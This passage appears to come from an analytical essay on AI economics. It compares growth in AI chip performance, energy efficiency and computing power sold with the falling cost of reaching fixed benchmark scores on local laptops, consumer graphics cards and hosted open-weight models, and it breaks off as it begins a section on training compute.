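Growth in Epoch AI's sales data can similarly be split into spending and price-performance. Between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, the performance sold per quarter rose 2.8-fold, as spending rose 1.56-fold and each dollar bought 1.8 times as much performance. In the year before, performance sold had risen 3.6-fold, mostly because spending rose 2.5-fold. In 2025, when Blackwell became dominant, better chips contributed more to the growth than higher spending did.

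The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may just reflect the wait for Rubin. Total available computing power has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, because that period includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that these totals are based on paper specifications and include chips that have been delivered but may not be running yet.

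China leads in open-weight models but has only a small share of these chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts its share of the AI computing power added since 2022 at about 10%, against 72% for the United States. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China under US export rules, also offers only about a third of the H100's arithmetic performance per dollar, although it reads memory faster. World totals are therefore a poor guide to how much hardware open-weight developers have had.

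### Energy efficiency

The most efficient AI chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, a rate that doubles efficiency in about 2.1 years. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a doubling time of two years, which fits that rate. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips also gives 40% a year, but its doubling time of 2.7 years is too long for that rate. In the overview's own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is growth of about 32% a year, which doubles efficiency in about 2.5 years.

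Performance per watt and performance per dollar have grown at similar rates, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it used to. Total consumption rises because companies buy more chips. If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per watt grows 1.4-fold, the power needed for each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. A data centre draws roughly twice the chips' combined rated power because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity.

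### The rates side by side

The right comparison for the falling price of a given score is the rate at which hardware improves per dollar. For energy, it is the rate per watt. The world's total computing power affects how much developers could use for training, and it would keep growing even if chips stopped improving.

| What grows | Measured | Annual factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | per chip | 1.41 | 2 years |
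| Peak performance of AI chips bought, 2023–2025 | per dollar | 1.49 (1.36–1.66) | 1.7 years |
| Performance of AI chips since the early 2010s | per dollar | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
| Performance of leading AI chips, 2024 estimate | per dollar | 1.30 | 2.6 years |
| 16-bit operations per second | per chip | 1.36 | 2.3 years |
| AI performance since 2015 | per chip | 1.6 | 1.5 years |
| Computation by the most efficient AI chips | per watt | 1.40 | 2.1 years |
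| Computing power sold each quarter since 2024 | world total | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Computing power available since 2022 | world total | 3.3 | 7 months |
| Memory bandwidth of chips shipped | world total | 4.1 | 6 months |
| 8-bit computing capacity, one year | world total | 2.6 | 9 months |
| Capacity for agent workloads, one year | world total | 4.6 | 5 months |

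## What better models gain on an unchanged laptop or graphics card

The best open-weight model that a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro could run scored 10 points on the Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. Almost all of that gain came from the models, because the 2024 laptop could probably have run the 2026 model at a usable speed. The claim that this progress is more than twice as fast as Moore's law is much less well supported, because the result depends on which scale is used.

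### The laptop comparison

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* identifies the highest-scoring open-weight model that the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale could run at each of five dates. The model had to be released by that date, fit in 128 gigabytes after ordinary quantization, and produce at least 5 tokens per second. Every score comes from version 4.0 of the index, so new tests can't explain the changes in score.

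| Date | Best model | Total parameters | Used per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 47 |

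The score rose to 4.7 times its starting value in 24 months, which is equivalent to doubling every 10.7 months. If it had doubled every 24 months, the pace of Moore's law, it would have reached only 20.

The scores in the middle of the table are less reliable than those at the ends. Qwen 2.5 72B was still available in March 2025, so by the article's rules the score for that month should be 16, not 14. The article also leaves out reasoning models that would have fitted easily. In data that Epoch AI collected from an older version of the index, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released that month, scored 48. The company's Qwen2.5 32B, which is the same size but doesn't reason, scored 26.

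The October 2025 score may be too low as well. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had beaten gpt-oss-120B on the index that August, and it would have taken up about 67 gigabytes if compressed as heavily as the DeepSeek model in the last row. Half of the two-year gain seems to fall between March and October 2025, but the real rise was probably smoother.

### How the newer models fit and run

The first three models in the table are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. The last two are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. The unused experts still have to be in memory, because the router may pick them for the next token.

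Skipping most of the experts helps a great deal on a laptop, where memory bandwidth usually limits the writing speed. The maximum is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

The M4 Max, Apple's top laptop chip from late 2024 to early 2026, reads 546 gigabytes per second. For the two types of model, that gives:

| | Dense, 70 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Data read per token | about 40 GB | about 2.7 GB |
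| Theoretical maximum (tokens per second) | 14 | about 200 |
| Reported speed (tokens per second) | 8–12 | 40–60 |

gpt-oss-120B reads about a fifteenth as much data per token but runs only about five times as fast. The formula leaves out work that doesn't shrink with the number of active parameters, such as choosing experts and looking back over the earlier text.

A test on a single graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 3090, shows the same pattern with memory use held almost constant. A user in *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, a forum thread that anana_ started in August 2026, timed two Qwen models with files of about 16 gigabytes each. The dense model uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token and generated 39 tokens per second. The mixture-of-experts model uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, a ninth as many as the dense model, and generated 144 tokens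 per second, 3.7 times as fast.

Quantization determines how many parameters fit in memory. A common method divides the parameters into small groups, each with its own scale factor. Suppose the 32 parameters of one group lie between −0.8 and 0.7. Four bits allow 16 values, so the software can round each parameter to the nearest tenth, and 0.234 becomes 0.2. The group takes up 128 bits plus 16 for its scale factor, an average of 4.5 bits per parameter. At that rate, 70 billion parameters need about 39 gigabytes.

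Two bits allow only four values. Spaced evenly over the same range, they would be 0.5 apart, and the largest rounding error would be five times as big. The programmer antirez therefore compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash unevenly, using about two bits per parameter for the experts, which make up most of the model, and eight for the parts that every token passes through. The whole model takes up 80.8 gigabytes, an average of 2.3 bits per parameter.

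How much this compression harms the answers is uncertain. The laptop article estimates a loss of 1 to 3 index points for dense models at four bits and slightly more for DeepSeek V4 Flash. gpt-oss-120B loses almost nothing, because OpenAI released it at about four bits. ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen 3.8 27B with 3.84 bits per parameter keeps 99.6% of full-precision quality, but ByteShape makes these compressed versions itself.

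The loss can also show up as extra time. Another user in anana_'s thread gave four-bit and eight-bit copies of the same model a programming job. The results were about equally good, but the four-bit copy wrote two to three times as much reasoning, apparently because it had more mistakes to correct. This is one person's experience, and the difference may come from the software rather than the number of bits.

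### Why the doubling time depends on the scale

If Artificial Analysis added 30 points to every score, the models, their ranking and the 37-point gap between the first and last models would stay the same. But the scores would rise from 40 to 77 and take about 25 months to double, slightly slower than Moore's law.

Even if the score of a model that fails at everything is a natural zero for the index, ratios between scores still depend on the share of easy questions, as they did on CritPt. If Artificial Analysis had given 30% of the weight to tests that every model passes, the two scores would have been 37 and 63. It could also have reported the odds of success or the failure rate, which contain the same information as the score but give different ratios.

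| Way of reporting the result | May 2024 | May 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 0.11 | 0.89 | 8 months |
| Score as published | 10 | 47 | 10.7 months |
| Score plus 30 points | 40 | 77 | 25 months |
| 30% of the weight on very easy tests | 37 | 63 | 31 months |
| Failure rate | 90% | 53% | 31 months (to halve) |

Transistor counts don't have this problem, because a chip with no transistors has a count of zero whatever anyone decides.

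Doubling times differ even more on other tests. *The LLM Time Machine*, a web page that also uses a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro, compares Qwen 2.5 72B from September 2024 with Qwen 3.6 27B from April 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, the score rose from 71% to 86%. At that rate, it would take nearly six years to double, though scores can't exceed 100%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 49% to 88%, a doubling time of 22 months.

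When the starting score is very low, a one-point difference can noticeably change the calculated doubling time. In Epoch AI's data from the older version of the index, Qwen-14B scored 2 in September 2023 and gpt-oss-20B scored 49 in August 2025. Both fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, so the score on that card doubled about every five months. If Qwen-14B had scored 1, the score would have doubled about every four months.

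Losses from quantization would have a similarly odd effect, slightly lowering the laptop's scores at both dates but making its progress look faster. If each laptop copy scored three points less than the hosted model, the MacBook's scores would be 7 and 44, and the doubling time would fall to nine months.

### What remains of the claim

In May 2024, the best model for this laptop scored a tenth of the available points on a fixed set of tests. Two years later, the best one scored almost half, a gain of 37 points that doesn't depend on where the scale starts. The gain also holds under a stricter comparison, in which the user keeps the old laptop.

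DeepSeek V4 Flash should run on the 2024 machine too, despite that machine's lower memory bandwidth. The model has 13 billion active parameters, most of which take up less than a byte each, so it reads at most about 13 gigabytes per token. At 400 gigabytes per second, its theoretical maximum is at least 30 tokens per second. gpt-oss-120B reached 20–30% of its theoretical maximum. At 20%, DeepSeek V4 Flash would still generate at least 6 tokens per second, above the article's limit of 5.

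A much smaller machine would now do almost as well. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46, one point less than DeepSeek V4 Flash, and needs only 15 gigabytes at four bits. This may be the more useful result for someone buying a laptop, because 128 gigabytes of memory is expensive. *The LLM Time Machine* estimates that Qwen3.6 27B writes 22 tokens per second on the newest MacBook Pro, compared with about 8 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

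Comparing a laptop model with an earlier closed model also avoids the problem of ratios. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* cites an Artificial Analysis report of April 2026 that gives 42 points to both Qwen 3.5 27B and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. So by May, about nine months after OpenAI released GPT-5, a laptop could run models that scored higher than GPT-5 at that setting.

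In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) calls the model the first local one that "makes sense as a general intelligence", having found earlier ones disappointing. Running it made the MacBook uncomfortably hot on the lap.

The index score doesn't measure how long a laptop takes to finish a task. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* listed the model's average time as 28.8 minutes per task on the current index, at a hosted speed of 64 tokens per second. At that average of about 110,000 tokens per task, a laptop writing 22 tokens per second would need about 84 minutes, and one running at the article's minimum of 5 would need about six hours. Llama 3 70B was slower per token, but it didn't write long reasoning before it answered.

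Part of the higher score therefore comes from spending more time on each question. The hosting company Qubrid lists Qwen3.8 27B's scores on version 4.1.1 of the index as 52 at the highest reasoning effort, 44 at medium effort and 35 without reasoning. Even 35 is far above what Llama 3 70B could do, so longer reasoning explains only some of the progress. According to the laptop article, the laptop's writing speed also falls by 30–50% after about 10,000 tokens.

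The evidence suggests that better models made the laptop far more useful while its hardware improved only modestly. Counting the transistors in Apple's chips wouldn't have made the comparison with Moore's law valid, because extra transistors without more memory or bandwidth do little for a laptop that runs language models.

### A forecast that is hard to check

The laptop article also predicts a score of roughly 75 by May 2027 on a laptop with the same memory. It presents this as a continuation of the 10.7-month doubling time, but that rate would give 47 × 2^(12/10.7), or about 102, on an index that stops at 100. A rise from 47 to 75 in a year means a doubling time of about 18 months. Adding the average yearly gain of 18.5 points to 47 would give about 66.

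Artificial Analysis changed the tests five weeks after the article appeared, which the article had warned might happen. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on version 4.0 and 38 on version 4.1.1. Its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52 in August 2026 but 20 on the much harder version 5.0.2 in November.

A rough conversion between versions suggests that progress was ahead of the forecast by August. Qwen3.8 27B scored 14 points more than Qwen3.6 27B on version 4.1.1. If the difference were the same on version 4.0, the newer model would score about 60. Converting its score using the closed models scored on both versions 4.0 and 4.1 gives about 59. A steady rise from 47 to 75 would have reached 54 by August.

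This conversion will become less reliable with each new version, because models lose different numbers of points. To check the forecast properly in May 2027, someone would have to run that month's best laptop model on the ten tests of version 4.0. By then, several of those tests may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

### The lag on a consumer graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models a single gaming graphics card could run matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The newest card in the study, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500.

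To decide which models count, Epoch AI added up three uses of the card's memory:

memory needed = parameters + KV cache + software overhead

Epoch AI assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical at four bits. The KV cache takes up 6.6 gibibytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens, and overhead takes up about 2 gibibytes. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, or 22.4 gibibytes (a gibibyte is 7% larger than a gigabyte). That leaves 13.8 gibibytes for parameters, enough for about 27 billion. Epoch AI set the limit at 28 billion for this card and 40 billion for the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090.

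Epoch AI then drew one straight line through the scores of the best models within these limits and another through those of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average gap in time between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (users choose between two models' answers) | 12.4 months |

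The first three measures overlap, because the version of the Intelligence Index that Epoch AI used included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The lag on LMArena is much longer, which could be because developers tune small models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI considers such tuning more likely for small open models and warns that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. But LMArena is also imperfect, because people may prefer an answer for its style.

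The study did change hardware, moving to the RTX 5090, which has a third more memory and raised the limit on model size by over 40%. In Epoch AI's data, the best model for the new card by August 2025 was Qwen3 30B-A3B, with 53 points on the older index, about six months after a closed model first passed that score. The best model that also met the old card's limit was gpt-oss-20B, with 49 points and a lag of eight months. By this estimate, the larger card added about four points and shortened the lag by about two months, far less than the models had gained since 2023.

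These estimates assume a short text, which favours large models. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the KV cache to about 15 gibibytes. By the same formula, the RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters and the RTX 4090 for about 11 billion.

Newer designs have eased this problem. According to a user in anana_'s thread, Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models need 13 gigabytes of memory for a text of 200,000 tokens. That is less than a tenth of the memory per token that Epoch AI assumed.

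Epoch AI had not published a newer estimate by November 2026, but Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released on 14 August 2026, allows a rough update. Quantized to four bits, it needs 16 to 19 gigabytes, according to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, so it fits on an RTX 4090 or a Mac with 24 gigabytes of memory. Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) describes running it as a coding agent on a 64-gigabyte Windows laptop.

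Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that this score is only one point below that of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. The first closed model to match GLM-5.2 on the index was GPT-5.4, from early March 2026. If GPT-5.4 was also the first closed model to reach 52, Qwen3.8 27B was a little over five months behind the leading closed models when it came out. That lag is slightly shorter than Epoch AI's average of 6.3 months for the same index, but a lag measured on release day is usually shorter than an average over time.

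Users disagreed about whether the score was deserved. In anana_'s thread, one user reported excellent results on a private test of programming and research, while another thought the model was far worse than others with similar scores. anana_ pointed out that the model did slightly worse than Qwen3.6 27B on factual questions and wrote nearly twice as many tokens per task. A small model can store fewer facts, though it can make up for some of this by searching the web.

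Qwen3.8 27B trails closed models by more on version 5, which has harder tests. In August, it was 11 points behind Claude Opus 5, then the leading closed model. It scores 20 on version 5.0.2, 38 points below the 58 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored when version 5.0 came out. Closed models have improved since August, but the new version also gives more weight to long agent tasks, which may be harder for a small model. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months would be too short for those tasks.

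Small models have also kept improving since August. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* ranks Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini above Qwen3.8 27B on the Progress Index. Both are within the 40-billion-parameter limit that Epoch AI used for the RTX 5090. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that most frontier capabilities will probably be available without restrictions in less than a year, which leaves regulators little time to respond.

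## How fast the price of a given score falls once hardware gains are removed

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score with the best-value open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 3 for better models, better software and any change in hosts' profit margins. By this measure, open-weight models have improved faster than hardware, but the margin of error is wide and the result doesn't hold at every score.

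### Why the score has to stay fixed

Unlike the laptop's doubling time, the price of a fixed score doesn't depend on where the scale starts. Suppose a user looks up the cheapest model each year that scores at least 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Adding 30 points to every score and to the requirement would change neither the qualifying models nor their prices. The yearly fall in that price and the yearly fall in the price of computing are both ratios of dollars to dollars.

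Comparing the prices of models with different scores reveals little about progress. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares GPT-3's 2020 list price of $60 per million input tokens with the $1 that OpenAI charged for its budget model GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026. That 60-fold fall is about twofold a year, not much faster than chips improved, but GPT-5.6 Luna is a far better model. A buyer who wanted only GPT-3's score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, could have paid about $0.07 per million tokens by October 2024, according to price data that Epoch AI collected.

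### Prices for open-weight models

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) made the most useful estimate for open-weight models in *The Price of Progress*, first released in November 2025. They recovered old Artificial Analysis price pages from the Internet Archive and took the lowest price any host charged for each model. They then multiplied that price by the number of tokens the model used, including reasoning tokens, which they took from Epoch AI's benchmark records, to get the cost of running the whole test.

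They then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

log(cost) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × log(score / (1 − score)) + *b*₂ × time

The second term accounts for the higher cost of better models. The coefficient *b*₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost for models with the same score. If it is −1.53, the cost falls by a factor of exp(1.53), or 4.6, each year.

For their main results, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one. Their benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME mathematics test and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

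| Benchmark | Models | Yearly price fall | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | best-value, open and closed | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | best-value, open only | 4.6-fold | 2.2–9.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | every open model | 1.2-fold | 0.6–2.4 |
| Mock AIME | best-value, open and closed | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 |
| Mock AIME | best-value, open only | 4.7-fold | 1.9–11.3 |
| Mock AIME | every open model | 2.7-fold | 1.4–5.2 |
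| SWE-bench Verified | best-value, open and closed | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32 |

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in the price of a given score at 5- to 10-fold a year for best-value models. The estimate for the software benchmark is too uncertain to use because it is based on only 13 prices and its uncertainty interval includes price increases. Almost all the models tested on that benchmark were closed, so it has no open-weight estimate.

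Across all open models, not just the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than hardware improved. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap score on these tests, such as fast responses. That's plausible, and a buyer can ignore bad-value models. But counting only the best-value models makes a price fall more likely. At any given score, a new model is included only if it is cheaper than the earlier ones, so the included models would get cheaper over time even if prices varied at random. The saving is real for the buyer, but some of it may come from having more models to choose from.

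The focus on open-weight models is meant to remove the effect of profit margins. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open model, so a host that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper one. The developer of a closed model faces no such direct competition, so its price can fall because a rival model has appeared rather than because costs fell. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely case of this among models scoring 40–60% on GPQA Diamond, where closed models' prices dropped suddenly but open models' prices didn't.

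Prices for all best-value models fell only 1.15 times as fast as those for open ones on GPQA Diamond, but 2.5 times as fast on the mock AIME. Shrinking margins might explain the difference, but the intervals overlap so much that it could also be chance.

Hosts' prices are still an imperfect guide to costs. A listed price may include a premium for quick responses that a patient user doesn't need. The cheapest host may also run a more heavily quantized copy of the model than the one Epoch AI tested. These factors affect the yearly fall in price only if they change over time.

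### Dividing out the hardware

If the price of a score falls by a factor *P* each year and hardware accounts for 1.49, then:

remaining factor = *P* / 1.49

hardware's share = log 1.49 / log *P*

The share uses logarithms because the two causes multiply. A 4.6-fold fall is 1.49 times 3.09, so the logarithm of 4.6 is the sum of their logarithms.

| Yearly price fall (*P*) | Remaining factor | Hardware's share |
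|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 58% |
| 2.2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 4.6 | 3.1 | 26% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 17% |
| 13 | 8.7 | 16% |
| 30 | 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 34 | 10% |

Hardware gains lower the price 1.49-fold a year, so everything else contributes more than hardware whenever the price falls more than 2.2-fold a year (1.49 squared). The central estimates for best-value open models are about twice that threshold. The lower ends of their intervals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the data don't quite rule out that hardware contributed as much as everything else.

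Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, with hardware gains removed, the price of a given score falls by a factor of 3.2 a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on the mock AIME. They divided the total yearly fall by 1.43 because they read Rahman's 30% a year as a fall in the cost of computing. Rahman's figure was for growth in performance per dollar, so the divisor should have been 1.30, which gives 3.5 and 3.6. Dividing by the newer estimate of hardware gains, 1.49 a year, gives 3.1 for both, so the error makes little difference.

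The study's timing could matter more, because it covers almost exactly the period when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. During that switch, performance per dollar in Epoch AI's sales data grew about 1.8-fold a year. Dividing the study's price decline by 1.8 leaves a factor of 2.6, well above hardware's contribution. But hosts don't replace all their chips at once, so their costs probably fell more slowly than the price of new computing power.

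After removing hardware gains, the remaining factor of 3.1 a year means that the cost of a fixed score would halve about every 7 months on unchanged hardware. Chip performance per dollar doubles about every 21 months, so by this measure open models have improved almost three times as fast as hardware. This resembles the popular claim about Moore's law, but here both rates describe what a dollar buys.

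Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor to algorithmic progress, which they define broadly to include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. It also includes more efficient software for running models and any changes in margins that competition among hosts did not remove.

The average covers large differences between score levels. When Gundlach and colleagues ran separate regressions for bands of GPQA scores, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Hardware accounts for three-quarters of the fall in the lowest band, so model improvements did not outpace hardware there. Both figures include closed models, but prices for open models also fell fastest at high scores.

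### Epoch AI's faster estimates

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) covers open and closed models together and reports a faster fall. Across five benchmarks of science, mathematics and games, the price of a given score had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

Dividing 13 by 1.49 gives 8.7, but this isn't comparable to the open-model figure of 3.1 as a measure of technical progress. The 8.7 includes any fall in closed developers' margins, and it covers a longer period that includes the large price falls of 2026.

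Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this price falls six times as fast as the price of computing did. They are evidently comparing exponential rates, so the price of computing would have fallen by a factor of about 1.5 each year. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), the computing data end in 2001. The comparison works only because AI chips have improved at a similar rate since then.

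In a 2025 study, Epoch AI had found falls of anywhere from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50. The study identified the cheapest model that matched an earlier model's score on each date, then fitted a line to the logarithm of the price. GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond shows how this worked:

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
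| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | $0.12 |

The price falls 40-fold a year according to the fitted line, but only about 26-fold if you compare just the first and last prices. Most of the drop came in the spring of 2024, and prices then hardly moved for seven months. GPT-4 scored only 33% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25%, so a model could match it without knowing much science.

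The figure of 900 is even less reliable. It comes from GPT-4o's score on the same test, for which the data contain just four models. The price fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, but nobody observed a 900-fold drop.

By February 2026, Epoch AI no longer relied on this study. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) instead gives a rough rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. It calls the earlier data poor evidence because they left out reasoning models and were unusually vulnerable to tuning for benchmarks.

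### The first months after a score is reached

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at the start and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slowed evenly in between, the price would fall about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. An average such as 13-fold a year therefore depends on how many recently reached scores it includes.

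Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one with a new capability. Another, simpler cause is probably that the first model to reach a score is usually a flagship that its developer built to be as capable as possible, and a small model built to be cheap follows some months later. Neither effect is strong evidence about the long-run efficiency of AI.

The slower rate is a better basis for forecasting the price of a capability that has existed for a couple of years. Dividing 4.7 by 1.49 gives 3.2, close to the result for open models. The match may not be a coincidence, because an open model usually reaches a score some months after a closed one, when part of the early premium has already gone. Defenders should expect the price of a capability that has just appeared to fall much faster.

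A cheaper model may also match an earlier one on a particular test but be worse at other tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna came out eleven weeks after OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.5, at a fifth of the price per token. In Kaliaperumal's comparison, Luna won 7 of 10 tests of agent and professional work but lost 14 of the 23 tests overall. On a test of recalling details from long texts, it scored 41% against GPT-5.5's 82%. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. If so, the price of a given score falls faster than the price of the ability the test is meant to measure.

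### Subsidised prices

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies lose money, so investors are paying part of their users' bills. If companies charge less for a task than it costs them, part of the fall in price may reflect this subsidy rather than progress.

A constant subsidy doesn't affect the trend, though. If companies always charge half their costs, prices fall as fast as costs do. For subsidies to explain the 13-fold fall with no improvement in models or software, companies that started by charging full cost would have to charge 11% of it after one year and 0.15% after three. Subsidies could have added a factor of two or three in total, but they can't have driven a fall this fast for years.

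The open-model estimate is more exposed to this objection because it covers only 19 months. Over that time, the remaining price decline of 3.1 times a year compounds to about 6 times. Hosts could have produced all of that decline by going from charging three times their costs to charging half their costs. The cheapest hosts probably did not have such large margins in 2024, but a smaller shift in the same direction would bring the true yearly factor below 3. Epoch AI looked for signs of shrinking margins in its 2025 study and found no clear evidence either way.

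### Cost per task and price per token

A lower price per token saves nothing if the model writes proportionally more tokens. Reasoning models often do, so Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a whole test. In Epoch AI's 2025 study, which excluded reasoning models, the price per token for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond fell 400-fold a year, while the cost of running the test fell 200-fold. That was the largest difference among the six trends Epoch AI checked.

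Token prices can also rise while the cost of reaching a given score falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell about threefold, so each of the newer model's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much.

Roodman and Bye's main example seems to show an extreme drop in the number of tokens used. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. At the July list price of $6 per million output tokens, 0.04 cents buys fewer than 70 tokens. Unless Epoch AI used a discounted price, the newer model must have answered with almost no written reasoning.

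For the Intelligence Index, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses Artificial Analysis' measured cost per task. By August 2026, a given score cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. The index includes many agent tasks, so 1.49 probably understates the hardware gain here. But even if agent capacity per dollar tripled in that year, the price would still have fallen tenfold with hardware gains removed. The prices cover both open and closed models, so part of that tenfold fall may again come from shrinking margins.

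Erol and colleagues' *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures the cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and is right half the time costs 20 cents per correct answer. On complex quantitative tasks, the lowest cost per correct answer roughly halved every few months.

Neither measure includes the cost of having people check the work. Mira, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, expects the full cost of finished work to fall much more slowly for this reason. Suppose a job needs $10 of computing and $10 of human checking. If the computing becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls only from $20 to $10.77. The cost of checking limits what users gain, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with hardware, which is only about computing.

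### Why the best models cost more

The price of the highest score available has been rising, even as the price of any given score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running each new record-setting model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. These models are larger and write longer reasoning. In one of their examples, the price of inference falls 10-fold but the best result needs 100 times as much of it, so that result becomes 10 times as expensive.

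Some progress in scores comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer from best-value models grew about 3.7-fold a year, but only about 2-fold after Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the cost of running the test. Higher spending explained much less of the progress on the mock AIME, where the same adjustment reduced annual growth in the odds from about 13-fold to 9-fold.

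The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this creates a lasting expense, because a company pays for inference every time someone uses the model but pays for training only once. Epoch AI replies that the expense is temporary at any given level of capability. If a new kind of task costs $50,000 at first and the price falls 10-fold a year, it costs $500 after two years. Both points can be true, because a user who always wants the newest capability will keep paying the high initial price.

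In November 2025, open-weight models offered much of the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and medium prices, while closed models had most of the highest scores.

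## How much less compute, size and energy a given score needs

The training compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year by the best central estimate, and perhaps 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with someone else's score. The number of parameters needed has fallen about elevenfold a year on common benchmarks but has barely changed on tests of obscure facts. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. These quantities are measured in operations, parameters and watts, so profit margins and subsidies can't distort them.

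### Training compute at the frontier

Ho and colleagues start from the capability scores that became the ECI. They assume that capability rises by a fixed amount each time a developer multiplies the training compute by a given factor and keeps the algorithms and data the same:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

*C* is the model's capability and *F* is the number of operations used to train it. The slope *k* is how much extra compute raises capability, and *b* is the quality of the training recipe. When *b* rises, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute.

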